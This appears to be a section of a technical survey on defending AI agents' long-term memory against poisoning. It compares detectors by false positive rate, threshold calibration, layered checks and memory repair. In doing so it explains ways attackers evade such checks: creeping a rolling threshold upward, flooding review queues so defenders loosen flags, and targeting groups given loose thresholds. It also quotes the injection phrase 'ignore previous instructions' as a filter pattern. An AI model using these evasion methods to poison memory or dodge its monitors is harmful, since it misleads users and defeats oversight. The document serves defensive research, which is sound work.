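MemShield's measured false positive rate averaged 9.6% across 48 test configurations and exceeded 10% in 23 of them, yet its abstract describes the full system as staying within the 8.2% bound. The bound probably covers only the judge. MemShield also has a separate metadata check, with a threshold that about 5% of clean sets should exceed. In the worst case the two rates add up to about 13%, which is above the measured average.

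The results for one model, Mistral-7B, support this explanation. Its judge gave so many clean memories a probability near 1 that the calibrated threshold rose to 1.0, which no memory could exceed. The false positive rate was still 6.4%, and all of those alarms must have come from the metadata check.

Small samples explain part of the variation between configurations. Each configuration used 30 clean sets, so one false alarm changes its false-alarm rate by 3.3 points. If the true rate were 9.6% everywhere, about 16 of the 48 configurations would still exceed 10% by chance. The developers say the bound applies to the average over configurations, not to each one, and recommend recalibrating with at least 200 clean sets.

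### When no threshold works well

*Local Sparsity* points out that a false positive guarantee does not limit the miss rate. The Mistral judge stayed within its false positive limit by flagging nothing, so it missed every attack. The Llama-3.1-70B judge had a usable threshold but caught only 31% of attacks. Calibration does help identify useless judges before any attack arrives, because a threshold of 1.0 shows that a judge is useless.

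MEMSAD has a better score but the same problem. With the threshold at two standard deviations, Gowda observed no false positives, but the check caught only 40% of the entries from one attack and 20% from another. It caught none from a third, AgentPoison, until Gowda calibrated it with questions containing the attacker's trigger phrase, which a real defender might not know.

If harmless and poisoned items often get the same scores, moving the threshold only exchanges one error for the other. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) states the limit for checks that use only embeddings when documents enter a text store. Let *d* be the total variation distance between attack data and harmless data, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same outcome. For any such check,

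$$r - f \le d$$

If *d* is 0.3, a check with a false positive rate of 5% can catch at most 35% of attacks. To catch 90%, it would have to flag at least 60% of harmless items. The extreme is to block everything, as the RejectAll control in *MemPoison* does to measure how much usefulness is lost. The limit doesn't apply if the check uses other evidence, such as the source of an item or how often questions retrieve it.

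Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a similar overlap in detectors that look for malicious instructions in text. An image-memory system could apply such detectors to words extracted from pictures. The best of three detectors they trained had an F1 score of 0.988 and a false positive rate of 1.2% on ordinary test data, but it flagged 31% of harmless messages that mentioned security, instructions or related topics.

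None of the three detectors, at any threshold, achieved an F1 of at least 0.95 on ordinary data while flagging at most 10% of the harmless security messages. This held across five training runs for each of the two neural networks. The full set of harmless test messages included some that Shire and Kim wrote to resemble attacks. In one run, 32.1% of this set had attack scores of 0.9 or higher, and 62.8% had scores of 0.1 or lower. Very few scores lay in between, so a small change of threshold would correct hardly any of the false alarms.

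Choosing the threshold by F1 also gave unstable thresholds. For the same detector, the best threshold on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five training runs. Error rates were still similar, because F1 hardly changed over much of that range. The chosen threshold could therefore look precise but depend on small chance variations in the data.

Sunil and colleagues say that memory systems need carefully calibrated trust thresholds, but calibration could not have helped with the entries that Gemini stored because they all had the same score. When scores are identical, defenders need a better way to score entries or more evidence.

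### When the data change

Conformal calibration assumes that the old and new harmless items are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. *PINE* (2026), which applies the method to decision trees, lists this as the condition for its guarantee. The condition fails, for example, if a dietary assistant calibrated on lunch photos starts to receive medical letters.

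Qian tested such a change by moving CognitiveGuard from shopping, where Qian had calibrated it, to other subjects.

| Subject | Attack success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 8.3% | 3.2% |
| Interior design | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| Travel planning | 11.8% | 4.8% |
| Healthcare | 18.5% | 8.2% |
| Healthcare, recalibrated | 9.7% | 3.5% |

In healthcare, both error rates more than doubled. If the 8.2% rate applies to each memory and errors are independent, about 35% of requests with five memories would lose at least one of them. Recalibration would reduce that share to about 16%.

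Qian does not explain what recalibration involved, but it probably changed more than the divergence threshold. Moving that threshold alone should reduce one type of error and increase the other, whereas recalibration reduced both. Qian may also have changed the relevance rule or the reference images for purification. A developer who adjusts only the threshold will probably not see the same recovery.

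The shopping row also matches CognitiveGuard's headline results exactly. If those results covered all 1,000 sessions in the proportions Qian gives, they should be closer to 9.6% attack success and 3.8% false positives. The headline figures, and perhaps the threshold table, may therefore cover only the shopping sessions.

A service can often notice a change like this in its false positive rate without knowing which items are poisoned. When attacks are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the share of items flagged nearly equals the false positive rate. Among 1,000 memories, a rate of 3.2% produces about 32 flags, usually between 21 and 43. A rate of 8.2% produces about 82, an increase the service would notice quickly. Someone would still have to inspect a sample of the flagged items, because a burst of attacks could also raise the count.

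To follow gradual change, a system can recalibrate on a rolling window of recent scores. A short window gives a noisy threshold, while a long one includes outdated scores. Gowda shows that the best window length grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^{2/3}$$

where *σ* is the spread of the scores and *Δ* is how far they drift at each step. If drift becomes eight times faster, the window should be four times shorter. This result assumes slow drift, so it does not cover a sudden move from shopping to healthcare.

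Rolling recalibration also lets an attacker influence the threshold. If the system adds the score of every accepted item to its set of harmless scores, an attacker can submit a series of slightly unusual images that each pass, gradually raising the threshold until a more harmful image passes too. Gowda acknowledges the related problem that MEMSAD's guarantee no longer holds if an attacker controls some of the past questions it uses. A defender can reduce the risk by calibrating only on confirmed items from trusted accounts, though this leaves fewer items to calibrate on.

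### Averages that hide some users

An average false positive rate can be acceptable even when some users get far more false alarms than others. Suppose the rate per memory is 1% for 90% of a service's users and 23% for the other 10%. The average is 3.2%, which is CognitiveGuard's default rate. If each request uses five independent memories, the first group would get at least one false alarm in about 5% of requests, and the second group in about 73%.

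Shire and Kim's text detectors raised false alarms much more often on legal texts than on medical ones. A simple model based on word frequencies flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts and no harmless medical ones. A small neural network flagged 25.4% of the legal texts and 0.2% of the medical ones, although its legal rate varied widely between training runs. A lawyer who stores scanned documents could lose a quarter of them to such a filter, even if the service received few complaints overall.

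Similar differences could affect image filters. Someone whose kinds of meals, clothes or home are rare in the reference photos may get higher anomaly scores for every upload. Qian does not report false positives by user, so there is no direct evidence on how much CognitiveGuard's false positive rate varies between users.

Calibrating each group separately would give each its own false positive guarantee, if the system can identify the groups. Each group would then need its own harmless scores. A 1% target takes at least 99 per group, or 4,950 for 50 groups. Small groups would need either more time to reach a working threshold or a higher target rate. Separate thresholds can also leave some groups less protected. If a group's harmless scores are very spread out, keeping its false positives at 1% requires a looser threshold, which lets more attacks through. An attacker who knows this could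 target that group.

### Attackers who choose the base rate

The cost rule treats *π* as fixed, but attackers decide how many poisoned images to send and to whom. A service might receive one poisoned image in 10,000 overall while one targeted user receives one in 20. For that user, a threshold of 0.7 is better than 0.8 once a missed attack is about four times as harmful as a false alarm. For the average user, it would have to be 1,970 times as harmful. A single threshold based on the average would leave the targeted user under-protected.

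The base rate is also hard to measure. *A Survey on Security Metrics* notes that a defender may have to estimate the base rate of unknown attacks, and counting confirmed attacks leaves out those that nobody noticed. In principle, the defender could estimate it from the share of items that the check flags, *g*:

$$\pi = \frac{g-f}{r-f}$$

This calculation works poorly when attacks are rare. If the false positive rate is uncertain by 0.4 percentage points, as in Qian's runs, the estimate of *π* is uncertain by about 0.45 points. That is 45 times the assumed base rate of 0.01%, so the calculation could not be used to distinguish a service under no attack from one where one image in 300 is poisoned.

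An attacker can also try to make the defender loosen the threshold. They could fill the review queue with thousands of harmless images that look suspicious, and the service might respond by flagging fewer images. The attacker could then send the poisoned ones. Limiting uploads per account and reviewing flags by source would make this harder, because one account could no longer dominate the queue.

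The miss rate can change as well. Gowda models the contest as a game in which the defender chooses a threshold first and the attacker, who knows it, chooses the most effective response. The defender then minimises the attacker's best retrieval rate plus a weight *λ* times the false positive rate. In terms of the earlier cost rule, with missed attacks in place of retrievals, that weight is

$$\lambda = \frac{(1-\pi)\,c_f}{\pi\,c_m}$$

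The attack success rate in this calculation must come from attackers who adapt to each threshold. Qian's strongest adaptive attack succeeded 24.7% of the time against the default settings, about three times the 8.3% in the threshold table. Qian does not report that attack's success rate at the other four thresholds, so the table does not establish which threshold is best against an adaptive attacker.

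## Combining fast and slow checks

A fast filter takes little time and computation but misses many attacks. A slow check catches more of them but takes seconds and extra model calls. A system that uses both needs rules for which images get the slow check and what to do when the two results conflict.

Suppose a fast filter catches 60% of poisoned images and flags 5% of harmless ones, while a slow check catches 90% and flags 3%. Assume for now that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other.

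### Three arrangements

If either check can block an image, an attack gets through only when both miss it, which happens 0.4 × 0.1 = 4% of the time. A harmless image has to pass both checks, so the false positive rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 = 7.85%. The slow check can skip images that the fast check has already blocked, but when attacks are rare this saves only about 5% of its work.

Alternatively, the slow check can examine only the images the filter flags, and the system blocks an image only if both checks flag it. The system then catches 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of attacks, fewer than the 60% the filter catches alone, because the slow check wrongly clears a tenth of the attacks the filter found. But the false positive rate falls to 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.15%, and the slow check runs on only about 5% of images.

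A system can also set two thresholds on the filter's score. It blocks images that score very high, accepts those that score low and sends the rest to the slow check. Suppose the filter blocks 20% of poisoned images and 0.1% of harmless ones, and accepts 20% of poisoned images and 80% of harmless ones. The slow check receives the remaining 60% of poisoned images and catches 90% of them, so the system catches 20% + 54% = 74% of all poisoned images.

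| Arrangement | Attacks missed | False positive rate | Images the slow check examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 40% | 5% | none |
| Slow check alone | 10% | 3% | all |
| Either may block | 4% | 7.85% | about 95% |
| Slow check confirms the filter's flags | 46% | 0.15% | about 5% |
| Slow check decides the middle band | 26% | 0.7% | about 20% |

Adding the filter to the slow check, and blocking an image if either one flags it, stops six more attacks in every 100 but raises the false positive rate by 4.85 percentage points. If one image in 10,000 is poisoned, then by the rule from the previous section, adding the filter is worthwhile only when a missed attack does at least as much harm as about 8,100 false alarms.

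In the two arrangements in the table that need less computation, an attack that gets an ordinary score from the filter never reaches the slow check. The best filter that Qian tested prevented 24% of otherwise successful attacks, so even a perfect slow check, run only on what that filter flagged, could have prevented at most 24%. When either check can block an item on its own, an attack has to get past both.

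### Shared blind spots

Two checks often miss the same attacks. Suppose one check catches 60% of attacks and the other catches 90%, but neither can recognise an unaltered photo of a false label. If 8% of attacks use such photos, at least 8% will get past both checks, twice the 4% expected if the checks missed attacks independently. An attacker who discovers this will send only such photos, and all of them will get through.

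In the worst case, the filter also misses every attack that the slow check misses. The combined miss rate is then 10%, the same as for the slow check alone, and the filter adds only false alarms. False alarms can overlap too. For example, both checks might flag a user's first holiday photo because it is unusual. If the filter wrongly flags every image that the slow check wrongly flags, the combined false positive rate is 5% instead of 7.85%.

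Checks are less likely to make the same errors if they use different evidence, such as the pixels, the sender and the effect on the agent's plan. Measuring how much their errors overlap requires running both checks on the same attacks and counting how many get past both.

Qian's results for CognitiveGuard allow only part of this comparison, because they include no figure for the recall check alone. The recall check stopped about four in five of the attacks that purification had let through. If it worked equally well on unpurified images, the check alone would hold attack success to about 15%. A measured rate well below 15% would mean that attacks that survive purification are also harder for the recall check to catch.

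### Sending only uncertain cases to a model

Wang, Brahma and Henao (2026) use a middle band in *SAGE* to reduce the number of model calls when an agent updates its text memory. They built the gate for efficiency and did not test it against attacks. SAGE is unrelated to SAGE-Mem, the defence that separates evidence from belief.

The gate measures how new a candidate fact is. It compares the candidate's embedding *c* with the embeddings *m*ᵢ of all *N* stored memories:

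$$s(c)=\frac{1}{\kappa}\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\kappa\cos(c,\,m_i)}\right),\qquad \nu(c)=\frac{1-s(c)}{2}$$

The number *κ* controls how much the closest memories count. When it is large, *s* is near the highest similarity to any stored memory, and when it is small, *s* is near the average. The novelty *ν* runs from 0 to 1. With a threshold of 0.10 and the paper's band width of 0.025, the rule works like this:

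| Novelty | Decision | Model call |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Ignore the fact as already known | No |
| 0.10 to 0.125 | Merge it with an existing memory | Yes |
| 0.125 or more | Add it as a new memory | No |

The actual threshold falls as stored memories get closer together. The band follows an idea from C. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that leave unclear cases undecided.

Only 2.7% to 10.6% of candidates fell in the band. With GPT-4o-mini on the LoCoMo conversations, the gate needed 2,297 calls to write memories, while Mem0, which consults a model about every batch of new facts, needed 3,217. Each write took an average of 1.76 seconds with the gate and 5.38 seconds with Mem0. The agent's answers, graded by a model, averaged 52.2% with the gate and 53.5% with Mem0.

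As a security check, this gate would send the wrong cases to the model. In the pesto pasta attack, nothing else in memory mentions the meal, so the false fact would probably score as new and enter memory unchecked. The gate could also block corrections to a false memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may drop distinct facts whose embeddings are similar. If "the snack bar contains no peanuts" is already in memory, the gate might ignore "the snack bar contains peanuts" as a repeat.

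A security gate would need a band based on suspicion instead of novelty, and its errors would have to fall inside that band, which they often don't. In one of Shire and Kim's runs, a band from 0.1 to 0.9 would have sent only about 5% of the harmless test messages to a slow check and blocked 32.1% outright.

### MemShield's three tiers

*MemShield* checks the four text memories that an agent recalls for a question. It looks first for signs that one attacker planted several of them together:

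1. A program scores the set's metadata and flags the set if the score is too high. This takes no model calls.
2. If the program does not flag the set, a model judges each of the four memories, and the system flags the set if the highest score exceeds the calibrated threshold.
3. Otherwise the agent may use the set.

The metadata score combines three numbers: the share of memory pairs written close together in time, one minus the number of distinct writers divided by four, and the largest share of memories from a single session.

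In the developers' example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich. The agent recalls four memories, of which three give the false answer "yes" and one is a genuine definition. The three false memories have the same writer and session, and were written within four seconds. Three of the six pairs are close in time (0.50), there are two writers among four memories (0.50), and three memories share a session (0.75). The combined score is 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flags the set without calling a model.

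MemShield's developers say that the judge handles borderline sets, but their algorithm sends it every set that the metadata check does not flag. Either check can therefore block a set.

That also affects the reported 67.8% reduction in judge calls. Each test configuration had 60 poisoned sets and 30 clean ones. If the metadata check flags 99% of the poisoned sets and 5% of the clean ones, it settles about 61 of the 90 without the judge, or 68%. Real traffic consists almost entirely of clean sets, so the metadata check would settle only about 5% of it and the judge would examine the rest.

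The judge also contributed little to detection. On average, it caught 38% of poisoned sets alone, while the metadata check caught 99% with or without the judge. The tested attacks favoured the metadata check because the developers excluded attacks that plant a single memory. Detection was 73% when a set contained only two poisoned memories, and it fell to 47% when attackers hid every sign of coordination.

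The metadata check needs no text, so it could work for images, but it could mistake a personal photo collection for an attack. If a user uploads an album and the agent recalls four photos from it, all four have the same writer, time and session. The three numbers would be 1, 0.75 and 1, all higher than in the sandwich attack. The check is better suited to a store that many people write to.

### How CognitiveGuard divides the work

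CognitiveGuard purifies every image, and it can run its slow check on every request or only on high-stakes ones, such as those about health or products over $100. It does not use a filter to choose what the slow check examines, so an attacker cannot avoid that check by making a picture look ordinary.

The table gives Qian's results for the shopping simulation. Attack success means that the poisoned memory changed the recommendation.

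| Configuration | Attack success | Added time per upload | Added time per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 82.3% | – | – |
| Purification only | 45.2% | 0.3 s | – |
| Light version | 12.1% | 0.3 s | 1.5 s |
| Full version, plans made in turn | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 6.5 s |
| Full version, plans made in parallel | 8.3% | 0.3 s | 1.8 s |

If a service can run the plans in parallel, the full version takes only 0.3 seconds longer than the light one and lets through about a third fewer attacks, though it still needs more computing. The light version's 1.5 seconds may include purification, since Qian's detailed breakdown gives 0.9 to 1.2 seconds for the slow check alone.

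Delays also depend on where the model runs. When the full version made plans one at a time, Qian measured delays of 6.0 to 9.0 seconds on local hardware and 4.0 to 12.5 seconds through an outside provider. When it made plans in parallel, the longest delay was 2.8 seconds.

The 8.3% figure appears to be based on running the slow check on every request. If the check runs on only half of the requests that attackers target, and purification alone protects the rest, average attack success would be about 27%. The average delay would halve to about 3.3 seconds if plans are made one after another. Reserving the slow check for high-stakes requests can still make sense, because the attacks that get through should do less damage. But the $100 limit is based only on price, and a false memory about an allergen could affect a $12 lunch order. A dietary assistant would have to treat every question about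 food as a health question.

Attackers who prepare for the defence succeed more often. Their success rate was 18.4% when they combined several ways of adapting to it, and 24.7% when they had full knowledge of the system. Even then, CognitiveGuard prevented 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. However, five independent attempts would give an ordinary attacker a 35% chance of at least one success and a fully informed attacker a 76% chance.

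Qian also tried training the search encoder to resist altered pictures, which adds only 0.05 seconds per request. Alone, the training reduced attack success to 52.1%, lower than any of the six fast filters did. Qian says that adding it to CognitiveGuard lowers attack success further, but gives no figure for the combination.

### What the checks cost on harmless tasks

Bhowmik measured how four text-memory defences affect an agent that is not under attack. Two make no model calls. One is a filter that looks for eight patterns, such as "ignore previous instructions", and the other is a provenance rule that blocks anything not from the user. The remaining two use the agent's own model, one to judge each turn before storage and the other to judge each memory at recall.

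| Defence | Extra tokens | False alarms | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern filter | 0% | none | +0.7 |
| Provenance rule | 0% | none | +0.8 |
| Model check at writing | 1.5% | 0.4% of turns | +4.7 |
| Model check at recall | 3.0% | 2.2% of memories | +0.6 |
| All four | 4.5% | 0.4% of turns, 1.3% of memories | +4.7 |

None of the defences measurably reduced accuracy, but the uncertainty ranged from ±2.4 to ±4.6 points, so the test could have missed a small loss. The provenance rule could not raise a false alarm because the conversations contained no record of origin, and the system treated every turn as the user's.

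Combining the defences added their token overheads together but caused no further loss of accuracy. The accuracy result is weak evidence about combining defences in general, because the checks on writing to memory blocked only three turns in each run. Defences that block more often might interfere with each other.

Many of the recall check's mistakes also did not show up in accuracy. An outside annotator reviewed 50 of the memories the check had dropped, and Bhowmik settled four unclear cases. Only two of the drops were justified. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, although only three of these turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Bhowmik suggests giving the check the question and the original conversation, which would use more tokens.

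The choice of model can distort such measurements. An earlier version of Bhowmik's study attributed a 4.4-point loss of accuracy to the recall check, but about two-thirds of that loss came from answering the questions with a different model from the baseline's.

These checks use few tokens because each judgement is short. CognitiveGuard's five extra plans per request probably use far more, though Qian reports only the delay.

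A strict filter can reduce accuracy much more. An attack paper also called *MemPoison*, separate from the study with the RejectAll control, tested a filter that discarded candidate memories with perplexity above a set limit. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model. Lowering the limit from 200 to 75 reduced attack success from 88% to 40%, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 86% to 71% because the filter also discarded useful memories.

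### What to do with a flagged item

The simplest response is to reject the item. That suits a stranger's instruction to forward every email, but if the check wrongly flags a harmless photo, the agent loses it permanently.

Sometimes the system can reject part of an item and keep the rest. The *MemPoison* study with the RejectAll control includes a defence that does this by removing suspicious passages from a candidate memory. A system that stores images could similarly discard a command printed in a picture and keep the user's message. This doesn't help with a false claim such as "the lunch contained no dairy", which has no harmless part worth keeping.

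Holding the item preserves it without letting the agent rely on it. *MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies this to text memory that several agents may share. The system quarantines a record that fails a check, records the reason, and can check it again later. When a new record contradicts an old one, the system normally favours the one from the source with more authority. If two different sources have equal authority, it holds the new record for the user to review.

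MemTX would need a change before it could handle pictures safely. It normally requires a record to reach a confidence of 0.6, but waives this for highly trusted sources, including the user. If it gave a false caption the user's level of trust because the user uploaded the photo, the caption would not have to meet that threshold.

Holding an item for review can also be dangerous. If the system holds a photo of a peanut allergy card, the agent may recommend peanut noodles before the review is finished. A held warning should therefore still make the agent ask before it recommends food. As a related safeguard, MemTX blocks irreversible actions, such as paying a refund, while certain unconfirmed records are pending, including the agent's own.

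Asking the user works best when the question is about what happened rather than about the image file. Few people could tell whether someone had altered the pixels of their lunch photo, but most could answer "Did this meal contain cheese?" They are also more likely to remember the answer that day than three weeks later.

The number of questions a user sees depends on how the system combines its checks. In the example at the start of this section, a user who uploads 20 harmless photos a week would get about three questions every two weeks if either check could raise one, but about one every eight months if both had to agree. People who see too many questions may start approving everything.

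*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) sets a stricter standard for memories from untrusted sources. A memory gains authority only if at least two independent trusted parties support it or the user newly authorises the specific action. Approving one lunch order would therefore not make the memory behind it trustworthy for later orders.

The response can also depend on the source. Torres and colleagues apply a screen at recall that keeps instructions from trusted sources and discards instructions from other sources.

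### Removing what a bad item left behind

Suppose the dietary assistant stored the altered pesto photo with the caption "a bowl of fruit". From the caption it derived the memory "Tuesday's lunch contained no dairy", then a weekly summary, "the user ate no dairy this week", and then a shopping list. If the user reports the mistake and the assistant deletes only the photo, four false or doubtful items remain. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent memory, copies may also remain in logs, embeddings and cached prompts.

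Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose a repair in three steps:

1. The system follows recorded links from the bad item to everything derived from it and withdraws all of it from use.
2. It rebuilds what it can from the remaining evidence. The weekly summary can draw on the other six lunches, and the shopping list has to wait for the new summary. The caption and the memory about Tuesday have no other support, so the system removes them.
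3. It returns a rebuilt item to use only if the item passes validation and any repaired items it depends on have passed too.

Withdrawing everything first prevents the agent from using the old summary while the system writes a new one.

Zhao and colleagues tested MemoRepair on records of agents using tools and completing long tasks, after deletions, corrections and changes to tools. None of the tests involved an attack. Six existing memory systems, including Mem0, left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected items available for use. MemoRepair left none, but its design ensures this when the recorded links are complete, as they were in the tests.

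Rebuilding was much less successful. The table shows the share of potentially repairable items that returned to use.

| Test | Event | MemoRepair | Attempting every possible repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | Deletion | 22.4% | 24.6% |
| ToolBench | Correction | 45.1% | 48.8% |
| MemoryArena | Deletion | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| MemoryArena | Correction | 33.1% | 35.6% |

MemoRepair skips some repairs to reduce computation, but the last column shows that this made little difference. More items survived when the system received a corrected source, so asking the user what the meal really was could preserve more items than deleting the photo.

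*Stashbird* (2026) handles derived items differently, by recording which conversations support each fact. When someone deletes a conversation, the system keeps facts that have other support and withholds affected summaries until it has rewritten them. This preserves true facts, but a false claim would also survive if the attacker had planted it in two conversations and the defender found only one.

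When an agent recalls a memory, *MAP-Graph* (2026) traces the memory's ancestry and lowers trust in it if it descends from a poisoned source, so nothing needs to be deleted. The system links each new memory to the memories and sources that were available when the agent wrote it. This makes missing links less likely, but it may also lower trust in memories that the poisoned item never influenced. For example, if five recalled photos were in view and one was poisoned, everything the agent wrote at that point would become suspect.

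All of these repairs depend on links that the system recorded when it wrote the memories. *Always-On Agents* warns that summaries which discard their sources also remove the links that a later deletion would follow.

Repairing memory also cannot undo everything the agent did based on it. When MemTX withdraws a false belief, it marks reversible actions for correction and records the others as permanent effects. The repair comes too late if, for example, the assistant has already ordered a meal containing dairy and the user has eaten it.
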